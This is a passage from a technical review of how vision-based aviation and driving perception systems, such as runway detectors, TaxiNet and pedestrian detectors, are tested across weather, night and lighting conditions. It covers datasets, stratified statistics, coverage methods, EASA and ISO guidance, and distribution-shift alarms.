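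Runway edges are more reliable than corners when part of the runway is hidden, because any visible stretch of an edge gives the direction of the whole line. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) trained a detector at Airbus to find the four edges and the centreline as well as the corners. Calculating position requires at least three features. The detector supplied three accurate ones in 71.3% of real test images with corners alone, and in 99.3% with lines added.

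Those percentages are for runways partly outside the image, not runways in fog. Fritsch and colleagues also did not calculate aircraft positions, and three lines are not always enough to do so. For instance, the two long edges and the centreline don't show how far along the approach the aircraft is.

At night, a runway has the same overall shape as by day but different colours and textures, because its surface is mostly dark and lights outline it. The edge lights can stand slightly outside the painted edge. If they are 2 m outside it on each side, a 45 m runway appears 49 m wide, and a system that measures between the lights underestimates the distance to the runway by 8%. Approach lights in front of the runway can cause a larger error if the detector includes them in its bounding box.

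When the runway points towards a low sun, glare covers the far end and a wet surface reflects the light into the camera. Snow can hide the white stripes at the start of the runway, which both versions of LARD require to be present. Ploughing may also create false edges. If ploughs have cleared only the middle 35 m of a 45 m runway, the edges of the cleared strip make the aircraft seem 29% farther away than it is. The strip has the right shape, so a check on the corners' geometry would probably accept it.

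### LARD and LARD 2.0

The best-known public collection of runway images, described in *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025), contains very little variation in weather, season or lighting. First released in 2023, it has 14,433 training images of 32 runways. These images were made with Google Earth Studio, which lays satellite photographs over a model of the terrain. The main task assumes clear daylight without clouds or precipitation. The test set adds 2,221 synthetic images of other runways and 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings, some of which count as "edge cases".

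Synthetic images are easier to label because someone marks the corners of a runway on the map once, and the software calculates where they appear from any camera position. But the satellite photographs used to render these images show the lighting and season in which they were taken. Changing the date in the software does not put snow on the grass or remove a shadow that was there when the satellite passed.

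*LARD 2.0* is much larger, with about 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports. It renders the same camera positions with three satellite imagery tools (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator). The satellite tools cannot add clouds or weather and have little support for night, so the whole dataset is limited to good conditions to keep the sources comparable. The simulators can produce night, bad weather and different seasons, but *LARD 2.0* leaves those images to future work. Its images also stop 280 m before the runway, and *Keyline Detection with YOLO* cites the lack of partly visible runways as its reason for not using LARD data.

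Detection scores are high in these favourable conditions. On airports it had not trained on, YOLOv8 reached an mAP of 0.967 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 0.812 at the stricter threshold of 0.75. Strict thresholds are hard to meet when the runway looks small in the image. If a distant runway fills a box 7 pixels wide and 16 high, moving the predicted box one pixel sideways lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.75.

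A detector's performance depends on how its training images were rendered. *LARD 2.0* compares eleven versions of YOLO11, each trained on one, four or all five of the image sources. The version trained on all five had the best average score. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on the rest, while the one trained on Google Earth did best on images from other sources. This is a problem for weather research, because X-Plane is among the few sources that can simulate weather, and many landing and taxiing experiments use it.

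Still, all five sources are synthetic, so agreement among them would not prove that a detector works on a real camera. The scores also do not measure performance in fog or darkness. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* likewise restricts its runway detection to clear daylight.

### Real runways by day and night

The clearest measurement on real images comes from *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, by Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) at Airbus and the French aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO. They trained the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 American airports and tested it on 200 day and 200 night images from eight other airports. Both test sets show the same airports, which avoids differences in location, one of the main problems in comparing clear and bad-weather driving images.

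They also used X-Plane to generate 5,000 day and 5,000 night images of 199 airports. The table gives average precision, in per cent, over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. "Feature matching" is a training method that penalizes differences between the network's features for real and simulated runways.

| Training images | Real day | Real night |
|---|---|---|
| Real day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated day and night only | 57.6 | 43.2 |
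| Real and simulated, mixed | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Real and simulated, with feature matching | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The detector trained only on real daytime images lost about three quarters of its score at night. Adding simulated images nearly tripled the night score, although none of the detectors had trained on real night images. Feature matching scored less than a point higher than simple mixing, a difference too small to matter with 200 test images.

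Adding the simulated images also gave the detector ten times as many pictures and far more airports to learn from, so darkness may not explain the whole gain. Chigot and colleagues trained a version with 10,000 simulated daytime images but report only its daytime score. Its night score would have helped to separate these effects. A detector trained on real night images would also have shown how much of the remaining gap came from the simulator and how much from darkness.

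Training on X-Plane images transferred better to real images here than *LARD 2.0* would suggest. A detector trained only on simulated daytime images scored 59.0 on real ones, slightly more than the detector trained on real images. This may be because the simulated set covered ten times as many airports. Faster R-CNN's pretraining on ordinary photographs may also have helped. Performance on other synthetic sources may also be a poor guide to performance on real runways.

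Companies own larger collections of real images, but the published results do not report bad weather and clear conditions separately. Fritsch and colleagues trained on 6,730 real images from 95 airports, including some taken at night and in bad weather. They show a successful example from a night approach and acknowledge that the training set has few night scenes. Their 683 test images come from only 38 approaches. If a tenth of those were at night, a separate night score would depend on about four approaches.

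Public videos only partly fill the gap. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) screened about 80 approach videos for *PASS*, their paper introducing a landing simulator. Together with LARD's real images, these yielded only 475 usable frames. Many others were blurred, or the cockpit blocked the view. The researchers note that experimenters cannot create bad visibility at will in flight tests or reproduce it systematically. The simulator can repeat an identical approach at noon, at dusk or in rain.

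A realism test checked whether simulated scenes resembled real scenes of the same type, such as desert or coast, more than those of other types. In five runs, between 90% and 95% of the simulated scenes passed. But the share of coastal scenes that passed at medium distance ranged from 49% to 93%, depending on random settings in the comparison. The test also covers only the general appearance of the landscape, so it cannot establish whether simulated fog blurs a runway corner by the right amount.

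A weather simulator can also supply pairs of clear and degraded images, which are almost impossible to photograph from a moving aircraft. In *Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing*, Pal, Singh and colleagues (2024) simulated landings at Atlanta in rain, fog and snow, with 6,340 frames of each. They trained one network to add weather to images and another to remove it. The paper reports detection scores for different image tilts but not for different weather, so the scores do not show how much removing the weather helps in fog. The only real landing photograph in the paper is a clear one with artificial weather added.

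### Simulated landings and other instruments

Methods that estimate motion from the scenery also work less well when the scenery is far away. A stereo camera measures depth from the shift between its two images. Zhu and colleagues simulated cameras 1 m apart with a focal length of 960 pixels, which gives a shift of 19 pixels for an object at 50 m but only a third of a pixel at 3,000 m. Much of the ground near an airport is also flat, with few distinctive features at different depths. In their simulations of the last 30 seconds of an approach, the estimated position drifted by 3 to 19 m with ORB-SLAM3 and by 20 to 41 m with VINS-Fusion. Both programs also used simulated motion sensors and were given their exact starting position.

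An independent measurement of height can greatly reduce the height error in a camera-based landing. Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, landed a simulated light aircraft at Ann Arbor using a camera for the last 800 m. The average errors were 4.4 m in distance, 0.28 m sideways and 0.69 m in height. Taking the height from a barometer reduced the height error to 0.03 m. A real barometer would be less accurate, because a pressure setting that is wrong by one hectopascal changes the indicated height by about 8 m.

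Shoouri and colleagues then searched for failures. They first gave the controller the aircraft's true position and added increasing errors until a search program found an approach that broke one of their landing rules. The controller tolerated sideways errors of up to 6.5 m and distance errors of up to 15%. The program tried only five samples for each limit, so a longer search might have found failures at smaller errors.

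In a second test, the aircraft's starting point varied by up to 10 m sideways and vertically. The landing rules held for sideways offsets between −6 and 7 m with true positions, but only between −4 and 6 m with the camera. The worst failures occurred when the aircraft swung so much that the runway left the image. The search did not vary weather or light, so these results measure the effect of geometry and control in clear conditions.

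*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a more complete system at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. The system compares the camera's estimate with satellite navigation, motion sensors and, where available, the airport's radio landing beam. If the camera system mistakes a ploughed strip for the full runway, its estimate should differ from the other readings. This protection is weaker at a small airport without a landing beam, or when satellite navigation has also failed, one of the situations vision-based landing is supposed to cover.

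They searched for failures by choosing the most informative cases to simulate and fitting a map of where the runway detector fails. This gave an estimated failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³ per approach, 58 times the example requirement of 10⁻⁴. They had stopped the search early, after 33 rounds, to illustrate what a developer could do about a bad result, such as using the detector only within two nautical miles (3.7 km) of the runway. The search varied only distance and approach angle, although the paper also lists weather and time of day as conditions a developer should cover. Because the simulated approaches were all in clear weather, the estimate can't be applied to real approaches over a winter.

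### TaxiNet and the moving shadow

Simulator searches have revealed more about how lighting affects perception on the ground. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. A neural network takes an image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer.

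In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested a taxiing system in more than 4,000 runs in the X-Plane flight simulator. Each run lasted 30 seconds and was set at a random time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., with one of six cloud types and sometimes rain. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. It had to come within 1.5 m of the line in 10 seconds and stay there.

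TaxiNet succeeded in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When Fremont and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with the true values in the failed runs, the controller always succeeded, so the failures came from perception.

TaxiNet consistently performed poorly in the early morning, when the light was dim. At 8 a.m. it did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did better under dark cloud. Averaging the results over the day could have made clouds appear to have little harmful effect.

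The afternoon result was surprising because the runway was bright and easy to see. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow fainter. To test whether the shadow caused the afternoon fluctuations, they repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, which isolated the cause more cleanly than most real-world experiments could. The fluctuations disappeared.

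They then retrained the network on the same number of images, drawn from the full range of times, clouds and positions:

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

After retraining on a wider range of lighting, the network performed consistently throughout the day under each type of cloud. It still failed where another runway crossed the first and interrupted its markings. The test conditions came from the same simulator, X-Plane, and the same ranges as the new training images, so low sun on wet concrete at a real runway could still cause errors that the simulator does not reproduce.

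Whether a system appears safe can depend on the time of day at which it is tested. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) reports 400 simulated runs of a taxiing controller under four cloud conditions. After 20 seconds, the average distance from the centreline was 0.29 m and the largest was 1.02 m. But all the runs took place between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., and the aircraft started closer to the centreline and at smaller angles to it than in the TaxiNet study. The result may reflect a better network, an easier test, or both.

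Other TaxiNet research also varies the lighting, but over a limited range. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) compares clear and overcast conditions from 7:30 a.m. to 2 p.m. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) searches for images that cause the controller to steer the aircraft off the runway, with time of day and cloud cover as the two environmental variables. All this evidence comes from simulation, and none of these tests includes a snow-covered centreline.

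### Drones and other aircraft in haze and at night

A runway's location is mapped in advance, but another aircraft may appear anywhere in the sky. Detect-and-avoid systems, which find such traffic and steer away from it, have to work while the other aircraft is still tiny in the image. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a light aircraft with an 11 m wingspan is less than 6 pixels wide at 2,000 m, and its body is about 1 pixel high. At a closing speed of 120 m/s, the two aircraft would meet about 17 seconds later.

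Haze with a visibility of 5 km, too thin to count as fog, removes 70% of the contrast at that distance. The loss is most serious when the other aircraft is already close in brightness to the sky behind it. Movement may not reveal the aircraft either, because on a steady collision course it stays at the same bearing. It hardly moves across the image and only grows, slowly at first.

At night the detector has to recognize an aircraft from a few points of light instead of its shape. These give little indication of distance, because a bright light far away can look like a dim one nearby. When the aircraft is below the horizon, its lights are also hard to distinguish from those of a town. Radar can provide the distance, as can a radio signal in which the other aircraft reports its position, although small drones and gliders may not carry a transmitter.

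A downward-facing drone camera looks through less air, but it views people from an unfamiliar angle. From a height of 100 m, a person's head and shoulders cover about 5 pixels. In mist with a visibility of 1 km, a person directly below keeps 74% of their contrast, while one 500 m ahead keeps only 22%. When the camera is tilted forward, people near the top of the image are therefore smaller and fainter than people near the bottom, so a single score for mist can hide a large difference between the two.

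At night, motion blur can cover much of a small target such as a person seen from a drone. If the drone flies at 10 metres per second and the exposure lasts 30 milliseconds, the ground moves 3 pixels in the image during each exposure, more than half the width of the person. A small drone can't carry lamps strong enough to light the ground as headlamps light a road, and a thermal camera usually captures each person in fewer pixels.

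These figures, calculated from geometry and the fog equation, show why detection should become harder, but not how many people or aircraft a particular detector would miss. Measuring that would require real flights past the same targets in clear air, in haze and at night, with recall reported separately for each distance.

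## Testing each condition separately

To report results by distance, weather or light, testers divide their images into strata. A stratum is one condition, or one combination such as rain at night, with a result of its own. The overall failure rate is the sum of the strata's failure rates e_s, each weighted by that stratum's share w_s of all cases:

$$e = \sum_s w_s\, e_s$$

In an invented example, a car meets 90% of its pedestrians in clear weather and misses 2% of them. It meets 8% in daytime rain and misses 5% of those, and it meets 2% on rainy nights and misses 30%. The overall miss rate is

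$$0.90 \times 2\% + 0.08 \times 5\% + 0.02 \times 30\% = 2.8\%$$

If the car moves to a city where the shares are 75%, 15% and 10%, the same model misses 5.25% of pedestrians, and more than half of the misses happen on rainy nights.

The overall rate can also improve while the worst stratum gets worse. Suppose an update lowers the clear-weather miss rate from 2% to 1.5% but raises the rainy-night rate from 30% to 45%. The update looks like progress in the first city, where the overall rate falls from 2.8% to 2.65%, but in the wetter city the overall rate rises from 5.25% to about 6.4%.

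Sakaridis and colleagues trained several segmentation models only on Cityscapes and tested them on ACDC. Over all the bad conditions together, DeepLabv3+ scored 41.6 mIoU and DeepLabv2 scored 38.0, but at night DeepLabv3+ scored 25.0 and DeepLabv2 scored 30.1. A team that chose between them by overall score would have picked the worse model for night driving.

A condition with weak results doesn't necessarily need its own model. HRNet trained on all four ACDC conditions beat the single-condition versions in every condition, by 2 points at night and 6 in snow, though it also had four times as many training images.

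### Why pooled mIoU is not an average

HRNet's scores in ACDC's four conditions average 73.5, but its score on all the images together was 75.0. The difference arises because the usual calculation adds up the pixels from every image before dividing. For a class c, with I the pixels in the intersection and U those in the union,

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_s I_{c,s}}{\sum_s U_{c,s}}$$

A condition with many truck pixels therefore dominates the score for trucks, and a different condition may dominate the score for bicycles. Suppose a segmenter's intersection and union for trucks are 700,000 and 1,000,000 pixels in fog, but 4,000 and 50,000 at night. The IoU is 0.70 in fog and 0.08 at night, for an average of 0.39. The pooled IoU is 704,000 / 1,050,000, or 0.67, which is close to the fog score despite the failure at night.

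ACDC may contain a case like this. A DeepLabv3+ model trained and tested only on night images scored 8.3 for trucks, while the models trained and tested only on fog, rain or snow scored between 61.7 and 69.3. The model trained on all conditions scored 67.7 for trucks on the pooled images. This model may have been better with trucks at night than the night-only model, but if the night images contain few truck pixels, its pooled score would be high either way.

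Pooled mIoU can exceed the mIoU in every condition. For example, a two-class segmenter might correctly label 90 of 100 truck pixels and 1 of 10 person pixels in fog, but 1 of 10 truck pixels and 90 of 100 person pixels at night. Its mIoU is 0.5 in both conditions. When the two conditions are pooled, it correctly labels 91 of 110 pixels in each class, so its mIoU is 0.83.

### How many images a condition needs

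A separate score for each condition is useful only if each condition has enough images. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that holds whatever the distribution of the scores. Suppose each of n images gets an independent score between 0 and 1, such as the share of its pedestrians that a detector finds. The measured average x̄ and the true average μ then satisfy

$$P\big(|\bar{x} - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

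Setting the right side to δ, the accepted chance of being wrong, and solving for the margin ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

ACDC has 500 test images for each condition. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is about 0.061. If a detector finds 70% of the pedestrians in an average foggy image, the true figure could be from 64% to 76%. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 takes 738 images.

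These margins hold for one stratum at a time. Four levels of light and six kinds of weather make 24 strata, and if each margin has a 5% chance of being wrong, at least one of the 24 probably is. To be 95% confident in all of them together, testers can divide δ by 24. Each stratum then needs about 1,374 images for a margin of 0.05, or about 33,000 in all. At ACDC's 3.3 hours per image, labelling every pixel would take about 109,000 hours, more than 60 years of full-time work, though drawing boxes would take much less time.

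Hoeffding's margin is wide because it assumes almost nothing about the scores. If a system fails on 10 of 500 images, the inequality allows a true failure rate of up to 8.1%, while an exact calculation for pass-or-fail results gives a range of about 1% to 3.6%. The inequality also doesn't apply to mIoU or mAP, because neither is an average of per-image scores. For those, testers can use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws recordings at random, recalculates the score each time and measures how much it varies.

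### Neighbouring frames and zero failures

A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 500 pictures in 17 seconds, but they all show much the same street. If each recording supplies m images, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two images from the same recording, the n images are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The real test images for Xwing's runway detector illustrate the problem. Durand and colleagues had 3,488 of them, from only nine flights, or about 388 per flight. They don't report ρ. If it were 0.1, the set would be worth about 88 independent images, and no number of extra frames from those flights could raise this above 90. If it were 0.5, the set would be worth 18.

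Durand and colleagues never put images from one landing into both the training set and the test set, which is good practice, but there are still only nine flights.

A test without any failures leaves uncertainty too. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 500 trials without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 0.6%. For nine flights, where the approximation is poor, the exact limit is 28%.

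The example requirement for the runway detector was at most one failure in 10,000 approaches. Demonstrating this by trials alone would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurred. Xwing's own cargo airline made more than 400 flights a week in 2023, so it could have collected 30,000 approaches in about 75 weeks. But if 2% of its approaches were at night in snow, demonstrating the requirement separately for snowy nights would take 72 years.

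### Where one condition ends and another begins

Fog and rain vary continuously, so the boundaries between categories are partly arbitrary. At 50 m, an object keeps 86% of its contrast in fog with a visibility of 1 km, but only 5% in fog with a visibility of 50 m. A single miss rate for fog therefore depends heavily on how much thin and dense fog the test contained. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the parts of their single-condition recordings in which the bad condition was intense. Its fog scores therefore apply to dense fog by day and are a poor guide to thin mist at dusk.

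Narrower strata reduce this problem but leave fewer images in each. Testers can instead fit a smooth curve of miss rate against visibility, so that images at 180 m help estimate the rate at 200 m. The curve can be wrong where the system changes abruptly, for instance when a camera switches to a longer exposure below a certain light level.

Differences also remain within a stratum after testers define it. Suppose the 30% miss rate on rainy nights comes from a test in which 80% of pedestrians were on lit streets, where the miss rate was 20%, and the rest were on unlit streets, where it was 70%. A rural bus service that meets 60% of its pedestrians on unlit roads would then have a miss rate of 50% on rainy nights. This is the pooling problem within a single stratum, and the ACG benchmark has it too because its night group mixes clear and snowy nights. In the simulated taxiing tests, the hidden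 variable was the aircraft's own shadow, which no one would have listed in advance as a weather condition.

Ranking conditions by mIoU can be misleading when pedestrians are the main concern, because the order can differ between classes. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained and tested DeepLabv3+ separately in each condition, its mIoU was higher in fog (68.7) than at night (59.2), but its score for people was lower in fog (53.5) than at night (67.4), probably because fog hides small, distant people first.

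It is tempting to look for these differences after the test, but searching through results produces false discoveries. If a model is equally good in 24 strata and testers compare each with the overall average at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one spurious "weakness" is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 71\%$$

assuming that the comparisons are independent. A surprising stratum is still worth investigating, but with new images.

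The choice of strata can also hide a weakness. If a detector misses 4% of pedestrians on dry nights and 30% on wet ones, and a tenth of the night test cases are wet, the combined miss rate for "night" is 6.6%. A manufacturer could also remove wet nights from the ODD after seeing the result. That may be sensible, but the remaining results will tend to look too good because the manufacturer chose the boundary to exclude failures that had already happened, so the restricted system needs a fresh test.

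EASA warns in its 2024 guidance that going back to change the data or the training may invalidate the test set and require a new one. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate certification team hold the test images and give developers only the scores and a general description of the failures. Defining the strata in writing before the test gives similar protection against redrawing them afterwards.

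### Covering the combinations

Ten parameters with four levels each have more than a million combinations, and most teams could not test each of them even once. A covering array reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of levels occur together in at least one test. With four parameters at three levels there are 81 combinations, but nine tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Light | Weather | Traffic | Road |
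|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Light | Residential |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Medium | Main road |
| 3 | Day | Snow | Heavy | Motorway |
| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Medium | Motorway |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Heavy | Residential |
| 6 | Dusk | Snow | Light | Main road |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Heavy | Main road |
| 8 | Night | Rain | Light | Motorway |
| 9 | Night | Snow | Medium | Residential |

The method assumes that no failure needs more than two conditions at once. The nine tests cover only a third of the possible combinations of three levels. For example, they omit rain at night on a residential street, where wet reflections, darkness and parked cars together could well hide a pedestrian even if no two of them would.

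The second assumption comes from software testing, where a fault usually appears every time its conditions occur, but a detector can fail only some of the time under the same conditions. If it misses 30% of pedestrians on rainy nights, a test with one pedestrian will probably pass. A covering array can help testers choose which strata to sample, but each stratum still needs many images to estimate its failure rate.

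Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, aim for every relevant combination instead of every pair. They work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), and their method has five steps:

1. Merge parameters that describe similar things, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation.
2. Work out which parameters depend on each other, and whether by physical law or only statistically.
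3. Remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. For a camera, sun glare at midnight would be one.
4. Divide each remaining parameter into bins, with the size of the bins set by how critical the parameter is.
5. Compare the bins with the tests already run, and list the combinations that no test has reached.

Coverage is complete when the ratio

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{required combinations that contain at least one test}}{\text{required combinations}}$$

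equals 1. The list of gaps is the most useful product, because each gap can become a new test.

The example in the paper is a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. It uses no camera, and its conditions are altitudes, speeds and times, which are easier to handle than weather. Even so, four of its five variables had 100, 32, 32 and 60 bins, or about 6.1 million combinations. The existing data held 1.97 million recorded states. Physical constraints removed roughly 60% of the combinations. Weather has fewer exact laws that rule combinations out. Snow at 25 °C is impossible, but heavy rain with a low sun is only unusual. Stefani and colleagues allow testers to leave out very unlikely combinations only if the certification authority agrees.

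Under this definition, a single data point covers a combination, so a system could have full coverage and still have a 30% miss rate on rainy nights. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this and describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour. Merging parameters can also hide a dangerous difference, so they recommend temporarily splitting the merged groups to check.

### Reweighting and simulation

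Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish completeness from representativeness, which is how well the test data reflect the conditions a system will meet. The two aims conflict because a representative set contains few images of rare conditions. If rainy nights make up 2% of driving, a representative set of 1,000 images has only 20 of them, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.30 at 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes 738 rainy-night images, and collecting that many by random sampling would take about 36,900 images in total.

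Testers can avoid this problem by collecting many images in every stratum and weighting the results by how often each condition occurs in use. Durand and colleagues recommend this for rare cases, and they want an ODD to list the conditions and state the expected proportion of each. With 500 independent cases per stratum, the estimate of 5.25% for the wetter city would have a margin of error of about one percentage point.

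Reweighting assumes that testers know the shares, that every stratum with a share has some images to weight, and that the failure rate within a stratum is the same in the test as in use. The last assumption is the weakest. If the wetter city's rainy nights were mostly unlit and had a miss rate of 50% instead of 30%, the overall rate would be 7.25%. This two-point error is twice the statistical margin, and testers could not detect it from the test images.

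Simulation can provide cases for empty strata, but its results need correcting for the difference between simulated and real images. One way is to recreate some real cases in the simulator and measure the difference directly:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{sim}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\text{real}_j - \text{sim}_j)$$

Each term is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Suppose a detector misses 22% of pedestrians in 10,000 simulated rainy-night cases. In another 200 cases, staged both on a test track and in the simulator, it misses 60 real pedestrians (30%) and 46 simulated ones (23%). Adding this 7-point difference to the original 22% gives a corrected estimate of 29%.

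How much the simulator adds depends on whether simulated failures occur in the same cases as real ones. If the two results differ in 16 of the 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 6.4 from the 200 real cases alone. If they differ in 40 pairs, the margin is 6.2 points, so the 10,000 simulated cases add almost nothing, even if the simulator's average failure rate is nearly right.

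The correction also applies only to conditions like those in the pairs. If the test track produced light rain, nobody knows whether the seven-point figure holds in a storm. Durand and colleagues say that flight tests should validate any simulator, and suggest flying the few cases their search found near the boundary between success and failure. Real tests are especially informative there because a small error in the simulator can change the result.

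### What standards and regulators ask for

None of the three most relevant sets of documents specifies a number of images or a pass mark for each kind of weather.

For cars, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance rather than by system faults, which ISO 26262 covers. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Testing by condition mainly addresses the known scenarios, and a combination of conditions that nobody thought to list remains unknown until the vehicle meets it.

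The 2022 edition is still the published one. ISO began a working draft of the second edition on 3 July 2026, and the requirements can still change at this early stage.

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a vocabulary for the conditions, listing temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates, illumination and connectivity as environmental conditions. It requires manufacturers to compare their test scenarios with the operational design domain (ODD) to analyse coverage, but does not cover test procedures for individual conditions. It also stresses the importance of testing outside the ODD.

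In the draft of that standard, ISO (2022) treats a broad condition listed by a manufacturer as including all its predefined subdivisions. If a car can cope only with light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour in the draft's example, its ODD must specify light rain, because "rain" alone would commit the manufacturer to heavy rain as well. The draft also lets conditions depend on each other, such as a top speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain. A test in rain at 40 km/h would then be inside the ODD and one at 70 km/h outside it, so the two tests would serve different purposes.

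Aviation guidance is more specific about combinations. In the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA expects test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". It gives snow and fog as examples of adverse conditions in which a developer should check a computer-vision model. It also calls for evaluating performance across all pairs of ODD parameters, first for the trained model and again for the finished machine-learning component. A covering array like the one above would be a natural way to plan these tests, but it would not supply enough cases to measure the failure rate for each pair.

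Developers must also use the test data to verify their generalization bounds, their claimed limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data. Using an approved function at another airport counts as a change, so EASA expects data covering the altered ODD and a new performance evaluation. An airline extending a summer-only system to winter at the same airport would presumably face similar demands.

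EASA does not prescribe a method, and Stefani and colleagues write that the process for demonstrating the necessary completeness is still undetermined. They note that EASA and Collins Aerospace, when they tried such a check, judged coverage from the distribution of two categories, mission pattern and operating environment, without a numerical measure.

The guidance is also not yet legally binding. In a September 2026 summary for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) reported that it had published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, and a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. Comments on the third issue closed on 12 August. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second regulatory proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to individual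 areas of aviation, but the September summary lists only the first.

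## Operating limits, run-time warnings and the record on the road

A system that has passed every test in rain and fog can still meet a storm worse than any it was tested in. To keep it within tested conditions, its makers need a written limit (the operational design domain, or ODD), a way to recognize when conditions are nearing it, and a safe response. The warning can come from a weather forecast, the car's own sensors, or software that compares new images with old ones. A robotaxi then has to slow down, pull over or stay in the depot without human help, while a driver-assistance system usually hands control to a person, who needs several seconds of warning.

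The limit can include a top speed for each condition. A car moving at speed v can avoid a stationary obstacle by braking only if it detects the obstacle from a distance of at least

$$d = v\,\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where τ is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. In the Virginia tests of Jiang and colleagues, detectors reliably found a dummy pedestrian from an average of 22 m on a clear day and 12 m on a rainy night. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², those distances allow speeds of 45 and 31 km/h. On ice, where the same car might manage only 1 m/s², a detection distance of 12 m allows just 16 km/h. A better detector would raise all three speeds, but it wouldn't give the tyres any more grip.

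### An alarm for gradual change

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, describe an alarm for robots that repeat the same task, such as aircraft taxiing along a runway. It relies on a simple idea: if conditions have not changed, nothing in a new image can reveal that it is newer than an old one. The alarm works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, it sets aside a random sample of earlier images.
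2. After each taxi run, it pairs one image from that run with one of the earlier images and shuffles the two.
3. A small neural network guesses which image is more recent.
4. The alarm updates a running score, then adds the new image to the network's training data.

After n guesses, of which S were correct, the score is

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S}}{\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e\right)^{n}}$$

A correct guess multiplies the score by about 1.46, and a wrong one multiplies it by about 0.54. These factors average 1, so a network that is merely guessing has no tendency to push the score up. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The score starts at 1, and a theorem called Doob's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches a threshold C:

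$$P\Big(\sup_n M_n \ge C\Big) \le \frac{1}{C}$$

Luo and colleagues set C to 100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the whole deployment, however many runs it includes. The alarm went off falsely in two of 300 simulated trials in which conditions did not change.

The guarantee requires that the order of the images carry no information when conditions are stable. Neighbouring video frames violate this requirement because they resemble each other, so the alarm uses only one image from each run.

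To test the alarm, Luo and colleagues simulated 1,000 taxi runs in X-Plane between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. The alarm started with images from before 5 p.m. and then received the evening images in order. It went off after 14.45 runs on average, at about 5:12 p.m. A version of TaxiNet, the steering network from the earlier taxiing tests, consistently failed after about 6:20 p.m., so the warning came 68 minutes before consistent failures began. An older martingale method warned at 7:25 p.m. on average, and in 34 of 100 trials it gave no warning.

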